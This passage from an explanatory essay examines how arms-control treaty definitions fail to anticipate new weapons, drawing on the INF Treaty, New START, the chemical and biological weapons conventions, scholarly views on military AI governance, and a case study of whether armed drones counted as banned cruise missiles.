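# Weapons that treaty definitions did not foresee, from armed drones and hypersonic gliders to AI

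## How arms treaties sort weapons into categories

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states ban, cap or restrict weapons. Some bind two countries and cover a single class of missile, while others bind nearly every country and outlaw a whole field of warfare. All of them need to define which weapons they cover, and negotiators write those definitions with the weapons of their own day in mind. A decade or two later, an army may field a new weapon that fits the definition by accident, or one that does what the treaty meant to prevent but falls outside the definition.

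An arms treaty without definitions would be hard to comply with and even harder to police. A general who has to scrap missiles needs to know which ones the limit covers. An inspector at a base needs to know whether an object counts as one weapon, three or none toward the total. When one government accuses another of cheating, the dispute depends on whether the weapon meets the treaty's definition, because the treaty does not prohibit a weapon outside that definition, however threatening it looks.

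### The parts of a category

In a hypothetical example, two countries share a lake, and each fears that the other will shell its lakeside towns. They sign a treaty to limit gunboats, which it defines as self-propelled surface vessels that carry a gun with a bore of 50 millimetres or more.

Inspectors cannot watch every boat, and sailors can bolt a gun on at night and remove it by morning. So the treaty also sorts boats into types by length, hull shape and engine. Once one boat of a type has carried such a gun, every boat of that type is classed as a gunboat. The treaty caps each side at forty guns and counts every gunboat as four guns, even if it has only two mounted. It exempts vessels built and used solely for rescue, because lifeboats that fire rescue lines from a small cannon would otherwise be gunboats.

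### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Fifteen years later, the police in one country build a remote-controlled raft, two metres long, that fires stun grenades at smugglers from a 60-millimetre tube. The raft counts as a gunboat because it floats on the surface, moves under its own power, and carries a tube that qualifies as a gun of sufficient bore. Each raft therefore uses up four of the forty guns, though none could shell a town. This is over-inclusion, which happens when a definition covers a weapon its drafters did not have in mind. Over-inclusion can be useful. If somebody later works out how to fire high explosive from the raft, the treaty will already limit it.

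Meanwhile, the other country's navy launches a boat that carries missiles but no gun. It can wreck a harbour from the far shore, but it doesn't count toward the total, so a fleet of fifty would be legal. This is under-inclusion, where a treaty's definition leaves out a weapon that does what the treaty was meant to limit.

Whether a treaty covers a boat can depend on details that have little to do with the danger it poses. If the navy puts its missiles on an old gunboat hull, the type rule covers the new boat even if it has no gun, unless the navy lengthens the hull enough to make it a new type. The definition is hard to fix, because changing "gun" to "weapon" would cover the missile boat but also every police launch with a rifle on board. Both terms also depend on agreement about what the treaty was for, which governments in a dispute often lack.

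### Four treaties

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional, and never to have them again. The two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to the history that accompanies the text in the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987). After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine continued as active parties alongside the United States. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 over a Russian cruise missile. Russia had made its own charges against the United States. One was that American armed drones were equivalent to the banned cruise missiles, according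 to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019).

New START limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. The two countries signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. The text, *New START Treaty*, limited each side to a total of 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers; 1,550 warheads on them; and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Russia's Avangard, a glider carried aloft by an ICBM, later raised the question of how the treaty's categories applied to such weapons. The treaty was to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

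The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its 193 parties may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, based in The Hague, carries out inspections. The convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, so a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use.

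The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, defines what it bans by purpose. It prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, and of equipment for using them in war. It has more than 180 parties but no inspectorate.

### How the two missile treaties built their categories

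The INF Treaty banned two classes of missile, one of which it called ground-launched cruise missiles (GLCMs). Article II defines a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies mostly on aerodynamic lift. According to the State Department report sent to the Senate with the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), the ban covered a cruise missile if it was ground-launched, was a weapon-delivery vehicle, and had a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The report defined a weapon-delivery vehicle as a missile of a type that either side had flight-tested or deployed to deliver a weapon, with any kind of warhead, even a simulated one.

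The negotiators also had to define range, and they did so differently for the two classes. For a new ballistic missile, range meant the greatest distance its owner had tested it to. For a new cruise missile, it meant the distance the missile could cover in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. An owner could therefore keep a ballistic missile below the 500-kilometre line by never testing it further, but limiting tests would not keep a cruise missile with a large fuel tank below that line.

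The type rule had the same purpose as on the lake. The White House told the Senate that an accuser did not have to prove that every missile of a type had a weapon-delivery role, because one test or deployment was enough to classify them all. The counting rules relied on what satellites could see. The launch canister of a Soviet SS-20, the mobile three-warhead missile whose deployment had led to the negotiations, counted as a complete missile unless the Soviet Union could show that it was empty. A cruise missile's airframe also counted as a complete missile. During the three years of destruction, each missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads listed for its type in a data annex, even if it carried fewer.

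The treaty exempted missiles developed and tested solely to intercept objects above the earth's surface. This protected air and missile defence. A cruise missile meant for ships could be tested from a fixed launcher on land without counting as a ground-launched cruise missile. Each side could also launch booster rockets for research from up to 35 fixed launchers.

New START defines terms in 90 numbered paragraphs but does not define its central term, "strategic offensive arms". The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the treaty instead lists the systems it limits and defines each so that modernised replacements are also covered. Some of those definitions reflect particular weapons. An air-launched cruise missile, for example, must be of a type that was tested from an aircraft or deployed on a bomber after 31 December 1986. The negotiators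 chose that date to exclude the Tomahawk, a naval missile that had flown from an aircraft before then.

New START defines a heavy bomber as a kind of airplane, an airplane as a kind of aircraft, and an aircraft as a "manned machine". A pilotless bomber with the same range and nuclear weapons would therefore not count as a heavy bomber under the treaty. This under-inclusion comes from the word "manned", which is three definitions away from the limit it affects.

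The counting rules changed from one treaty to the next. START I, the 1991 agreement that New START replaced, assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and counted that number for every missile of the type. New START counted what was on board. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that it counted one warhead for each reentry vehicle, the part of the missile's front section that survives the return through the atmosphere and carries a weapon to its target. Bombers were an exception, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on them from day to day and counting what was on board would have given zero. The negotiators settled on one warhead per bomber, though a bomber can carry many more, so the rule also reflected a judgment about which weapons both sides would rather see built. The United States justified it by arguing that bombers are too slow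 for a surprise first strike and so make a crisis less dangerous.

### Reading the words

When two governments disagree about whether a weapon fits a definition, international law supplies a method, set out in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. The convention's rules, however, reach beyond the states that joined it. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a treaty database, describes the convention as a codification of customary law, the rules that bind states through their settled practice.

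Under the general rule in Article 31, a reader must interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning "in their context and in the light of its object and purpose". Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any agreement the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The reader must also take account of the parties' later agreements about interpretation, and of later practice that shows they share an understanding. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning prevails. In ordinary speech, for example, a warhead is an explosive device, but New START uses the word as a unit for counting, and a reentry vehicle with a conventional weapon inside counts as one.

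Under Article 32, a reader may use the preparatory work and the circumstances of the negotiation to confirm a meaning already reached under the general rule. These materials can determine the meaning only where the general rule leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a result that is "manifestly absurd or unreasonable". Article 33 covers treaties in more than one language, such as the INF Treaty and New START, whose English and Russian texts have equal authority. Where the texts differ in a way the other rules cannot resolve, the reader must adopt the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose.

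On the lake, these rules help the owner of the police rafts more than the critic of the missile boat. The owner can point to a preamble about the shelling of towns, and perhaps to ten years in which neither side reported its rafts. If that fails, the owner can argue that counting a two-metre raft as four naval guns is absurd, which would allow the negotiators' notes to be consulted. The critic has little to rely on except the treaty's purpose, which can help to choose between meanings a word will bear but can hardly make a missile count as a gun. Even the owner's case is uncertain, because the words do cover the raft and a strict reader may answer that the parties could have written something narrower. A scholarly commentary, *Article 31 General rule of interpretation*, starts from the premise that nobody can draft a legal text that never raises doubts about its scope.

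### Changing the words

If interpretation does not settle the matter, the parties can change the treaty, and the procedure depends on what they want to change. The State Department's 1988 report describes two procedures for the INF Treaty. An amendment had to go through the same ratification as the treaty itself, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. But the protocols on inspection and elimination were full of technical detail, and the negotiators expected surprises, so they let the parties adjust those procedures in the Special Verification Commission, a standing body that also discussed compliance. These changes did not count as amendments and needed no ratification, as long as they were technical and did not alter the basic obligations.

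New START has the same division. Under Article XV, its Bilateral Consultative Commission could agree changes to the treaty's protocol that did not affect "substantive rights or obligations", but any other change required an amendment. Much of the commission's ordinary work was narrower. Its *Agreement Number 2* (2012), for instance, set how much flight data each side would hand over from its missile launches.

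How easily a definition can be changed therefore depends on where it appears. The INF Treaty defined "cruise missile" in its main text, where its commission had no power to make technical changes, so new wording would have required ratification. New START put its definitions in the protocol, which its commission could in principle alter. But the commission could not make changes that affected substantive rights, and a new definition that brought another weapon under the 1,550-warhead ceiling would almost certainly have done so. The parties could still agree, without ratification, on how to interpret the existing wording, and Article 31 of the Vienna Convention gives such an agreement weight.

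Unless a treaty with many members provides otherwise, its amendments follow Article 40 of the Vienna Convention. Every party has the right to take part in negotiating an amendment, but the amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it. Some members can therefore end up bound by a new definition while others keep the old one.

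## Four views of why definitions fail and what to do about it

Negotiators, lawyers and political scientists draw different lessons from cases like the police raft and the missile boat. Some think exact definitions work well as long as the treaty also has a procedure for updating them. Others think it is a mistake to define weapons by their parts, and would outlaw anything meant for a forbidden use. Sceptics of arms control argue that governments quarrel over wording when their relations are already bad, so better wording would change little. A more recent group, several of whom write about AI, expect technology to outpace any fixed text and want rules that will still work when something unforeseen appears.

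### Exact definitions and a way to update them

Pranay Vaddi (2019) defended exact definitions in *Bringing Russia's New Nuclear Weapons Into New START*. Vladimir Putin had unveiled four new strategic weapons in March 2018, and American opponents of extending New START argued that the treaty would not cover them. Vaddi, who had served on the US delegation to the treaty's consultative commission, answered these critics weapon by weapon.

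He argued, in part, that the definitions were valuable to the United States. Whenever Russia produced, deployed or moved a weapon that met one of them, it had to notify Washington. Each such missile or bomber carried a unique identifier, so American inspectors could follow it from the factory to the day Russia dismantled it. The United States got none of this information about weapons outside the definitions, so it had a reason to bring new weapons under the existing wording before giving up on the treaty.

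He argued that the Avangard glider already fitted the definitions. The Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile, was a harder case because New START counted the aircraft and not the missile. A Kinzhal on a short-range interceptor would fall outside the limits, and he thought it should, because the two together lacked the range of the strategic weapons the treaty covered. A Kinzhal on a longer-range bomber might be covered, since Russia's modernised bomber might fly far enough to meet the definition of a heavy bomber. If it did not, the United States could still raise the question of whether the bomber and missile together were a new kind of strategic offensive arm, New START's term for a future strategic weapon outside its existing categories.

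On this view, the parties can fix definitions that miss new weapons while the treaty stays in force. Negotiators cannot foresee every weapon, but they can agree in advance who will discuss new ones. Vaddi thought the commission had the right experts for this work, provided that the two capitals gave them the authority to settle issues. He expected talks on the Kinzhal to be slow. Russia would have to open bomber bases that it had never shown to inspectors, and the United States would probably have to address Russian complaints in return. He still preferred such talks to negotiating a new treaty, which he thought had a high chance of failing. He suggested that, in the meantime, each side could regularly notify the other of its work on strategic weapons that the definitions missed.

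*Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) takes a similarly practical approach to arms control in general and proposes nine detailed measures. According to the Global Democracy Coalition's summary, governments could adopt these singly or as a package to reduce each state's own security worries and the shared dangers of arms racing and inadvertent escalation.

The weakness of this approach is that a consultative commission can act only when both sides agree. A government whose new weapon falls outside a definition has little reason to help close the gap unless it gets something in return. The procedure also depends on the parties continuing to use it. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty was then a "hollow shell", in the words of the Atlantic Council (2026), until it expired three years later.

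### Banning by purpose

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Julian Perry Robinson, a British authority on chemical and biological weapons, favoured definitions by purpose, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion because it bans a whole field of substances except for permitted purposes, instead of listing banned items. Robinson and Meselson explain that the convention exempts permitted uses only if the types and quantities of a chemical fit the stated purpose. The same test applies to the ingredients of toxic chemicals. The convention also covers munitions and other devices specifically designed to harm people or animals with such chemicals.

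If a treaty bans only the chemicals on a list, a newly invented poison stays legal until the parties agree to add it. Under a general-purpose criterion, the poison is a chemical weapon from the first day if its maker intends it for war. The criterion also protects ordinary industry. A waterworks can store chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, because it needs the chlorine to disinfect water.

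The test of types and quantities keeps the criterion from depending wholly on private intent. If a factory claims to be making rat poison, a few drums would fit the claim, but enough to fill ten thousand artillery shells would not. Inspectors can compare the factory's stocks, orders and equipment with its stated business.

On the lake, a purpose-based treaty would ban any vessel intended for attacks on the other country's towns. It would ban the missile boat, which the word "gun" did not cover, and still allow the police rafts.

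Robinson and Meselson also wanted to hold individuals to this standard. They drafted an international convention that would make it a crime to develop, produce, possess or use chemical or biological weapons, modeled on earlier treaties against aircraft hijacking, piracy and torture. According to the Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law*, they refined the text after meetings with legal scholars at Harvard and Cambridge and published it in December 1998. The draft took its definitions from the two existing conventions. Criminal courts are used to applying a test of purpose, since they regularly infer intent from what a defendant bought, wrote and stored.

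Defining weapons by purpose is less useful for a treaty that allows some weapons and caps their number, because a cap requires countable units. Russia and the United States openly kept their long-range missiles for nuclear war, so asking what the missiles were for could not have separated the permitted ones from the surplus. A government accused of breaking a ban by purpose will also predictably claim that its purpose was peaceful, and someone then has to enter the factory to check.

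### Politics before wording

The British-American strategist Colin Gray traced the failure of arms agreements to relations between the powers rather than to treaty texts. In *House of Cards*, which covers the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear arms talks from 1969 onward, he argued that agreements had followed the state of those relations and done little to change it. In his view, countries that might go to war have the most to gain from limiting each other's weapons, but the risk of war also makes them unwilling to give up anything that matters. Countries on good terms can agree easily because they have little to fear from each other. Agreements are therefore "either impossible or unimportant", a phrase the book's jacket borrows from the columnist George Will.

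Gray thought the pattern was very old. His article *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, opens with the Eastern Roman emperor Marcian, who banned the export of weapons to the barbarians in 455. Gray saw much the same policy in modern agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles. Politics and greed, he wrote, had made such controls temporary and partial at best. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), which takes its title from the subtitle of Gray's book, the former senior Pentagon official David Trachtenberg dismissed as naive the belief that arms agreements ease international tension.

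If Gray is right, a dispute about a definition is a symptom of hostility between governments. Two friendly governments that noticed an odd raft on the lake would settle the matter quickly or ignore it, while two hostile ones would add it to a list of grievances. With a tighter definition, the hostile governments would only have looked for a different grievance. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that draws on Gray's work, describes the opposite failure, in which a sound definition can fail because nobody invokes it. A government that believes negotiations improve relations will want to protect them, so it hesitates to accuse the other side of breaking the rules and goes on observing the agreement itself.

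Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, also place the main obstacle outside the wording of treaties, but they do not think hostility alone rules out agreement. Arming is expensive, so even enemies should both gain from a deal to avoid it, and with enough inspection neither has to trust the other. But inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

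Coe and Vaynman put this into a model of two countries, one that may arm in secret and one that monitors it. A deal can deter secret arming only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one round, τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not succeeded, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is the total value the deal creates for the two countries, and G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment. δ is how much a country values the next round compared with this one. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, because the other country finds out either when the new weapons appear or when monitoring exposes the attempt. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. Better monitoring raises τ, which makes the condition easier to meet.

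But if monitoring reveals too much, the monitoring country will do better by attacking or outbuilding its rival than by keeping the deal. A deal can therefore work only if the openness needed to deter cheating is no greater than the most that is safe. Suppose that deterrence takes a 70 per cent chance of detection, but any access giving more than a 50 per cent chance would expose a country's air defences. The two sides will then not reach an agreement, however well they define the weapons.

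Their clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and visits to his palaces would have shown how he protected himself. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards where spies could count them. They did not limit armies or aircraft, partly because Britain feared inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. In the INF talks, arguments over inspection delayed the treaty even after the two sides had agreed on the level and scope of the limits.

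These cases and other Cold War negotiations cover arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but they come from only three historical settings, which Coe and Vaynman selected themselves. Gray's theory is harder to test, because without a measure of relations that is independent of the treaty, a historian can attribute any success to good relations and any failure to bad ones. On Coe and Vaynman's account, drafters can also still help by looking for something to limit that inspectors can count without learning much else. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Alex Weisiger (2024) places such design questions after the question of why adversaries would negotiate at all.

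### Governance that expects surprise

Writers who worry about speed argue that technology changes constantly while treaty parties rarely revise their texts. Rebecca Crootof's essay on treaties and new technologies, *Jurisprudential space junk*, takes its title from the debris that stays in orbit after satellites stop working.

In *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas observed that much of the international debate on military AI concerned lethal autonomous weapons and how to preserve "meaningful human control" over them. Armies could find many other troubling uses for AI, and rules written only for autonomous weapons might miss them. Maas asked how to design governance that is either resilient, meaning it keeps working as the technology changes, or adaptive, meaning it is easy to revise.

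His 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, covers more kinds of change. According to the Institute for Law & AI's abstract, governance must account for changes in how people use AI and how it affects society, AI's effects on international law, and shifting politics among the institutions involved. Many current approaches will prove too static unless they adapt.

Maas, in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, mentions a footnote on how the United States defined a supercomputer. Six revisions raised the threshold from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001, more than 400 times as high. The fixed number went out of date quickly, but the US government could raise it without asking other countries. Parties to a treaty with the same threshold would have had to agree to each revision, unless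 they had given a committee that power.

Elke Schwarz (2024), in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance*, sees a related difficulty in the systems that armies use to help choose targets. These systems rest on what she calls "iteration and impermanence". If developers keep revising a system after it passes a legal review, it may behave differently months later under the same name.

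Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* gives a reason besides speed to doubt fixed definitions. It examines which technologies most worsen the conflict between detection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman described. Inspectors have to look more closely if military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, and a closer look exposes many unrelated secrets if armed forces and businesses use the technology everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies by these two features and counted some twice because they had changed over time, for a total of 29 episodes.

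| Are military and civilian versions easy to tell apart? | Is the technology in wide use? | Episodes | Examples | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | Warships, aircraft, cruise missiles | Agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| No | No | 6 | Nuclear technology, hypersonic vehicles | Agreements in half the cases, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
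| No | Yes | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 | No agreements except on biological weapons, without verification |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the bottom row a "dead zone". By their own rating, 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory and five are neutral. A technology can also become easier to limit. In 1964 a proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American intelligence could tell them apart and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

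They expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Signs of a system's military use would be in its code, and few governments would show that code to a rival when they use similar methods throughout the rest of their forces and industries. So they suggest that states focus more on limiting what armies do with such technology than on limiting what they own. Other governments can observe an action's effects without inspecting the software, but they will detect a violation only after the damage is done. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* foresees a similar approach to nuclear weapons, combining limits on capabilities that states can monitor well enough with rules against behaviour that could escalate a crisis.

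This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the argument from speed. Vaynman and Volpe note that states can write flexible agreements to deal with an uncertain future, and that states have struggled to control some weapons even when everyone understood how they worked. If Vaynman and Volpe are right about AI, even a treaty that the parties could amend every month would fail to limit capabilities, because no inspector could tell who was obeying it.

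### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about whether the old definitions covered the new weapons, a factual question that the history of particular treaties can help settle. The case for exact definitions is strong if readers can apply them to an unforeseen drone or glider and reach an answer that both parties accept. It is weaker if the definitions often cover weapons they should leave out or miss weapons they should cover.

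If Gray is right, we would expect governments to have left treaties because of hostility or plain cheating, and to have used arguments about wording as a pretext. A treaty that collapsed because one side gained a real advantage through a gap in its definitions would count against that view.

Bans defined by purpose should cover substances invented after the treaty was drafted. But even if a ban legally covers a new poison, it might fail in practice because nobody can prove what the poison was for, or because governments that have the proof do nothing.

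With AI, the issue is whether its capabilities will change faster than any amendment procedure can update a definition. That depends on how soon a definition written today would stop fitting the systems that armies use, and how soon the parties could agree on a new one.

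## Were armed drones ground-launched cruise missiles under the INF Treaty?

In February 2001 the US Air Force fired a missile from a Predator, a small propeller-driven aircraft with no pilot on board. The INF Treaty had banned American and Russian ground-launched cruise missiles since 1988. It defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies mostly on aerodynamic lift, which also describes a Predator. On that basis, Russia argued from 2001 until the treaty ended in 2019 that the United States was building banned missiles. The United States replied that a Predator is not a missile because it can land and fly again.

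Armed drones were rare but known when the negotiators wrote the definition. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*, the US Navy had flown a drone helicopter that carried torpedoes and nuclear depth bombs, and retired it in 1971. In December of that year, the US Air Force launched a Maverick missile from a Firebee, a drone it normally used as a target. The Air Force then lost interest as the Vietnam War ended. In 1987, neither side had an armed drone in service that it would have wanted to ban or protect.

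### A Reaper against the definition

The MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, can fly for 27 hours and carry more than 1,700 kilograms of weapons, according to Army Recognition's *US drone policy reform confronts Chinese UAV influence and reinforces allied defense*. To count as a banned ground-launched cruise missile, it would have to meet the general definition in Article II(2) and the criteria for ground launch, weapon delivery and range.

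The Reaper, an armed drone, easily fits the treaty's general definition of a cruise missile. Its pilot sits in a ground station that may be thousands of kilometres away, and in ordinary speech an aircraft with nobody in it is unmanned even if somebody is steering it. The Reaper also has its own engine, and its wings hold it up for the whole flight.

An armed drone also takes off from the ground, although the treaty never defined "ground-launched". People who work with drones talk of launching them from runways. In *Predator's Big Safari*, a history of how the Air Force armed the Predator, Whittle (2011) writes that the team handling take-offs and landings in Uzbekistan in 2000 was called a "Launch and Recovery Element".

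The type rule in Article VII(1) required only one armed test or deployment to meet the weapon-delivery criterion. The Reaper carries Hellfire missiles and laser-guided bombs, and the United States has used it in several wars, so it clearly meets this criterion.

If the Reaper was a missile, the type rule would have covered unarmed Reapers as well as armed ones of the same type. The Italian air force has operated unarmed Reapers, as a photograph published by the Center for the Study of the Drone (2020) shows. Italy was not a party to the treaty, but the White House had told the Senate in 1988 that the ban on production also stopped the two sides from making banned missiles for other countries. An American company would therefore have put the United States in breach by building even an unarmed Reaper for Italy.

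Article VII(4) measured a missile's range as the distance it could fly in its "standard design mode" until it ran out of fuel. An aircraft that stays up for 27 hours passes the treaty's lower limit of 500 kilometres if it averages 19 kilometres an hour, and its upper limit of 5,500 kilometres if it averages more than about 204 kilometres an hour, or 110 knots. Whittle gives the older and slower Predator a top speed of 120 knots. A Reaper flown in a straight line until it ran out of fuel might therefore have gone too far to count as an intermediate-range missile, and the treaty did not limit cruise missiles with longer ranges.

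Whether it would have depends on the speed and load taken as its standard design mode, since an aircraft stays up longest when it flies slowly and carries little. The Predator is a clearer case. The National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014) describes the Pentagon's 1993 requirement that the aircraft fly 500 miles from its launch point and stay over a target for at least 24 hours. At the Predator's cruising speed of 80 knots, that mission and the flight home add up to a little over 5,000 kilometres, just inside the treaty's range band. Neither government relied on the upper limit in the public exchanges that followed, and both argued as if the drones' ranges fell under the treaty.

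### The first lawyers to object were American

The United States had worried about this question before Russia raised it. According to Air & Space Magazine, the treaty led Congress after 1987 to limit the Navy office in charge of drone development to "nonlethal" drones. In 2000 General John Jumper, head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, decided to arm the Predator drone. That June an officer from the Air Force's aircraft development centre briefed him on the choice of weapon and warned that a Pentagon committee would have to check the plan against existing treaties. That autumn Ramon Lopez wrote in *Flight International* that the treaty "effectively restricts armed, ground-launched UAVs" (unmanned aerial vehicles).

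In September 2000 the State Department's general counsel advised that an armed Predator would be a banned cruise missile. In emails that the National Security Archive published, one Air Force officer called the opinion a potential "serious setback" for the Predator and for the unmanned combat aircraft the service hoped to build later. Jumper urged the Air Force's chief of staff not to let the advice stand.

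Meanwhile, the engineers could not attach a missile to a complete Predator. According to Whittle, they took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses and ran wires from a missile on one wing to the computer in the fuselage. By 17 October they had done all they could without an answer from the lawyers, and then waited more than nine weeks.

On 21 December, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Compliance Certification of Predator Tests and the DARPA/USAF X-45A* (2000), Under Secretary Jacques Gansler certified that the planned Predator weapons tests complied with the INF Treaty and two other arms treaties. He did the same for the X-45A, an experimental unmanned aircraft designed from the start to carry weapons. Gansler's staff added that some changes, such as plans to put unmanned combat aircraft in Europe, would need another review, but they did not say which treaty required it. The condition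 may have had nothing to do with cruise missiles, because one of the other two treaties, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, limited combat aircraft there.

The Pentagon blacked out the legal reasoning when it released the certification, and accounts of that reasoning differ. The National Security Archive reports that the decision followed an intervention by Richard Clarke, the White House official in charge of counterterrorism, who had worked at the State Department during the INF talks. Clarke argued that the Predator, unlike a cruise missile, had no warhead and was a platform with landing gear, designed to return to base. According to the Aerospaceweb article *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the reviewers relied instead on the phrase "weapon-delivery vehicle", which they thought specific enough to exclude armed drones.

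These accounts show that competent American lawyers with no wish to help Russia could read the treaty and find that an armed drone was a cruise missile. Their government, which was keen to have the weapon, overruled them. The final decision may still have been right, but the lawyers' view makes it hard to dismiss Russia's reading in the later dispute as one nobody could hold in good faith.

### Russia's case

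Russia first raised the issue of armed drones in 2001, in the treaty's Special Verification Commission, and for years did so only in private. It made the complaint public in 2014, shortly after the United States publicly accused it of testing a banned cruise missile. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that American armed drones "evidently are covered by the definition of ground-launched cruise missiles", as quoted in English in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014). In the same statement, the ministry also complained about American target missiles and about launchers for missile defence in Europe.

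Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov repeated the charge in December 2018. He said that the drones fell into the treaty's category and that the two sides should resolve the issue within its legal framework, according to Interfax's *Issue of U.S.' strike drones must be resolved within legal framework*. The Russian Foreign Ministry made the charge most fully the following May, in its *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019). It accused the United States of unilaterally removing "heavy combat" drones from the treaty's scope, and said that these drones fully met the GLCM definition and could perform missions comparable to those of the banned missiles.

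The ministry did not set out the textual argument at length, but it can be made from Article II(2), which defines a cruise missile as a "vehicle" and does not require the vehicle to be one-way or to destroy itself. The preceding paragraph instead defines a ballistic missile as "a missile" that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight. The negotiators may have meant "vehicle" to cover more than "missile" would.

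The negotiators also wrote exceptions when they wanted them, such as those for interceptors and research rockets, but none for aircraft that return after a mission. A Russian lawyer could fairly ask why the United States should gain one through interpretation when every other exception required a paragraph of agreed text.

Russia's claim that armed drones and cruise missiles have comparable missions is weaker. A Reaper can destroy a target several hundred kilometres from its base, as a cruise missile can, but American Predators and Reapers were used mostly for surveillance. The Center for the Study of the Drone found that they released at least 1,588 weapons in 42,986 flights before 2014, fewer than four per hundred flights. The rate rose to about 17 per hundred from 2014 to the end of 2016, during the campaign against Islamic State. On average, the drones watched more than two targets per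 flight. A strict reader would answer that, under the treaty, it mattered only whether one vehicle of a type had been tested or deployed with a weapon, however seldom anyone fired it. That answer supports Russia's argument about the definition, but it does not depend on the missions being comparable.

Russia's word "heavy" also has no basis in the treaty, whose definition sets no minimum weight. A small armed drone that can fly for six hours at 90 kilometres an hour covers 540 kilometres, which is above the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. If Russia was right about the Reaper, the ban also covered many far lighter drones, including any that Russia built.

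### The American case

The State Department said in a fact sheet of 8 December 2017 that "the term 'missile' as used in the Treaty applies to one-way systems". DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) reproduces much of the fact sheet. The department listed five armed drones in American service, the Hunter, Shadow, Predator, Gray Eagle and Reaper, and said the treaty did not cover them because they were two-way and reusable. It added that Russian firms had been developing armed drones for years and that it understood the Russian government supported this work.

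The blog post *Shifting military technology and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear treaty* (2018) reports that Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, called drones "two-way, reusable systems" before Congress. The post adds that a cruise missile leaves its launcher behind and destroys itself in delivering its payload, whereas a drone takes off by itself, releases a weapon and flies home.

In the American view, the missile was the Hellfire that the Reaper drone carried, not the drone itself. The Hellfire is launched in mid-air, and the treaty's ban did not apply to air-delivered missiles, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains. An F-16 does not become a missile when it drops a bomb, and the Americans saw no reason to treat a drone differently because it has no pilot on board.

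The department's published argument rests on the word "missile", which does not appear in the part of Article II(2) that follows "means". But other parts of the treaty make the American reading more plausible than the fact sheet alone does.

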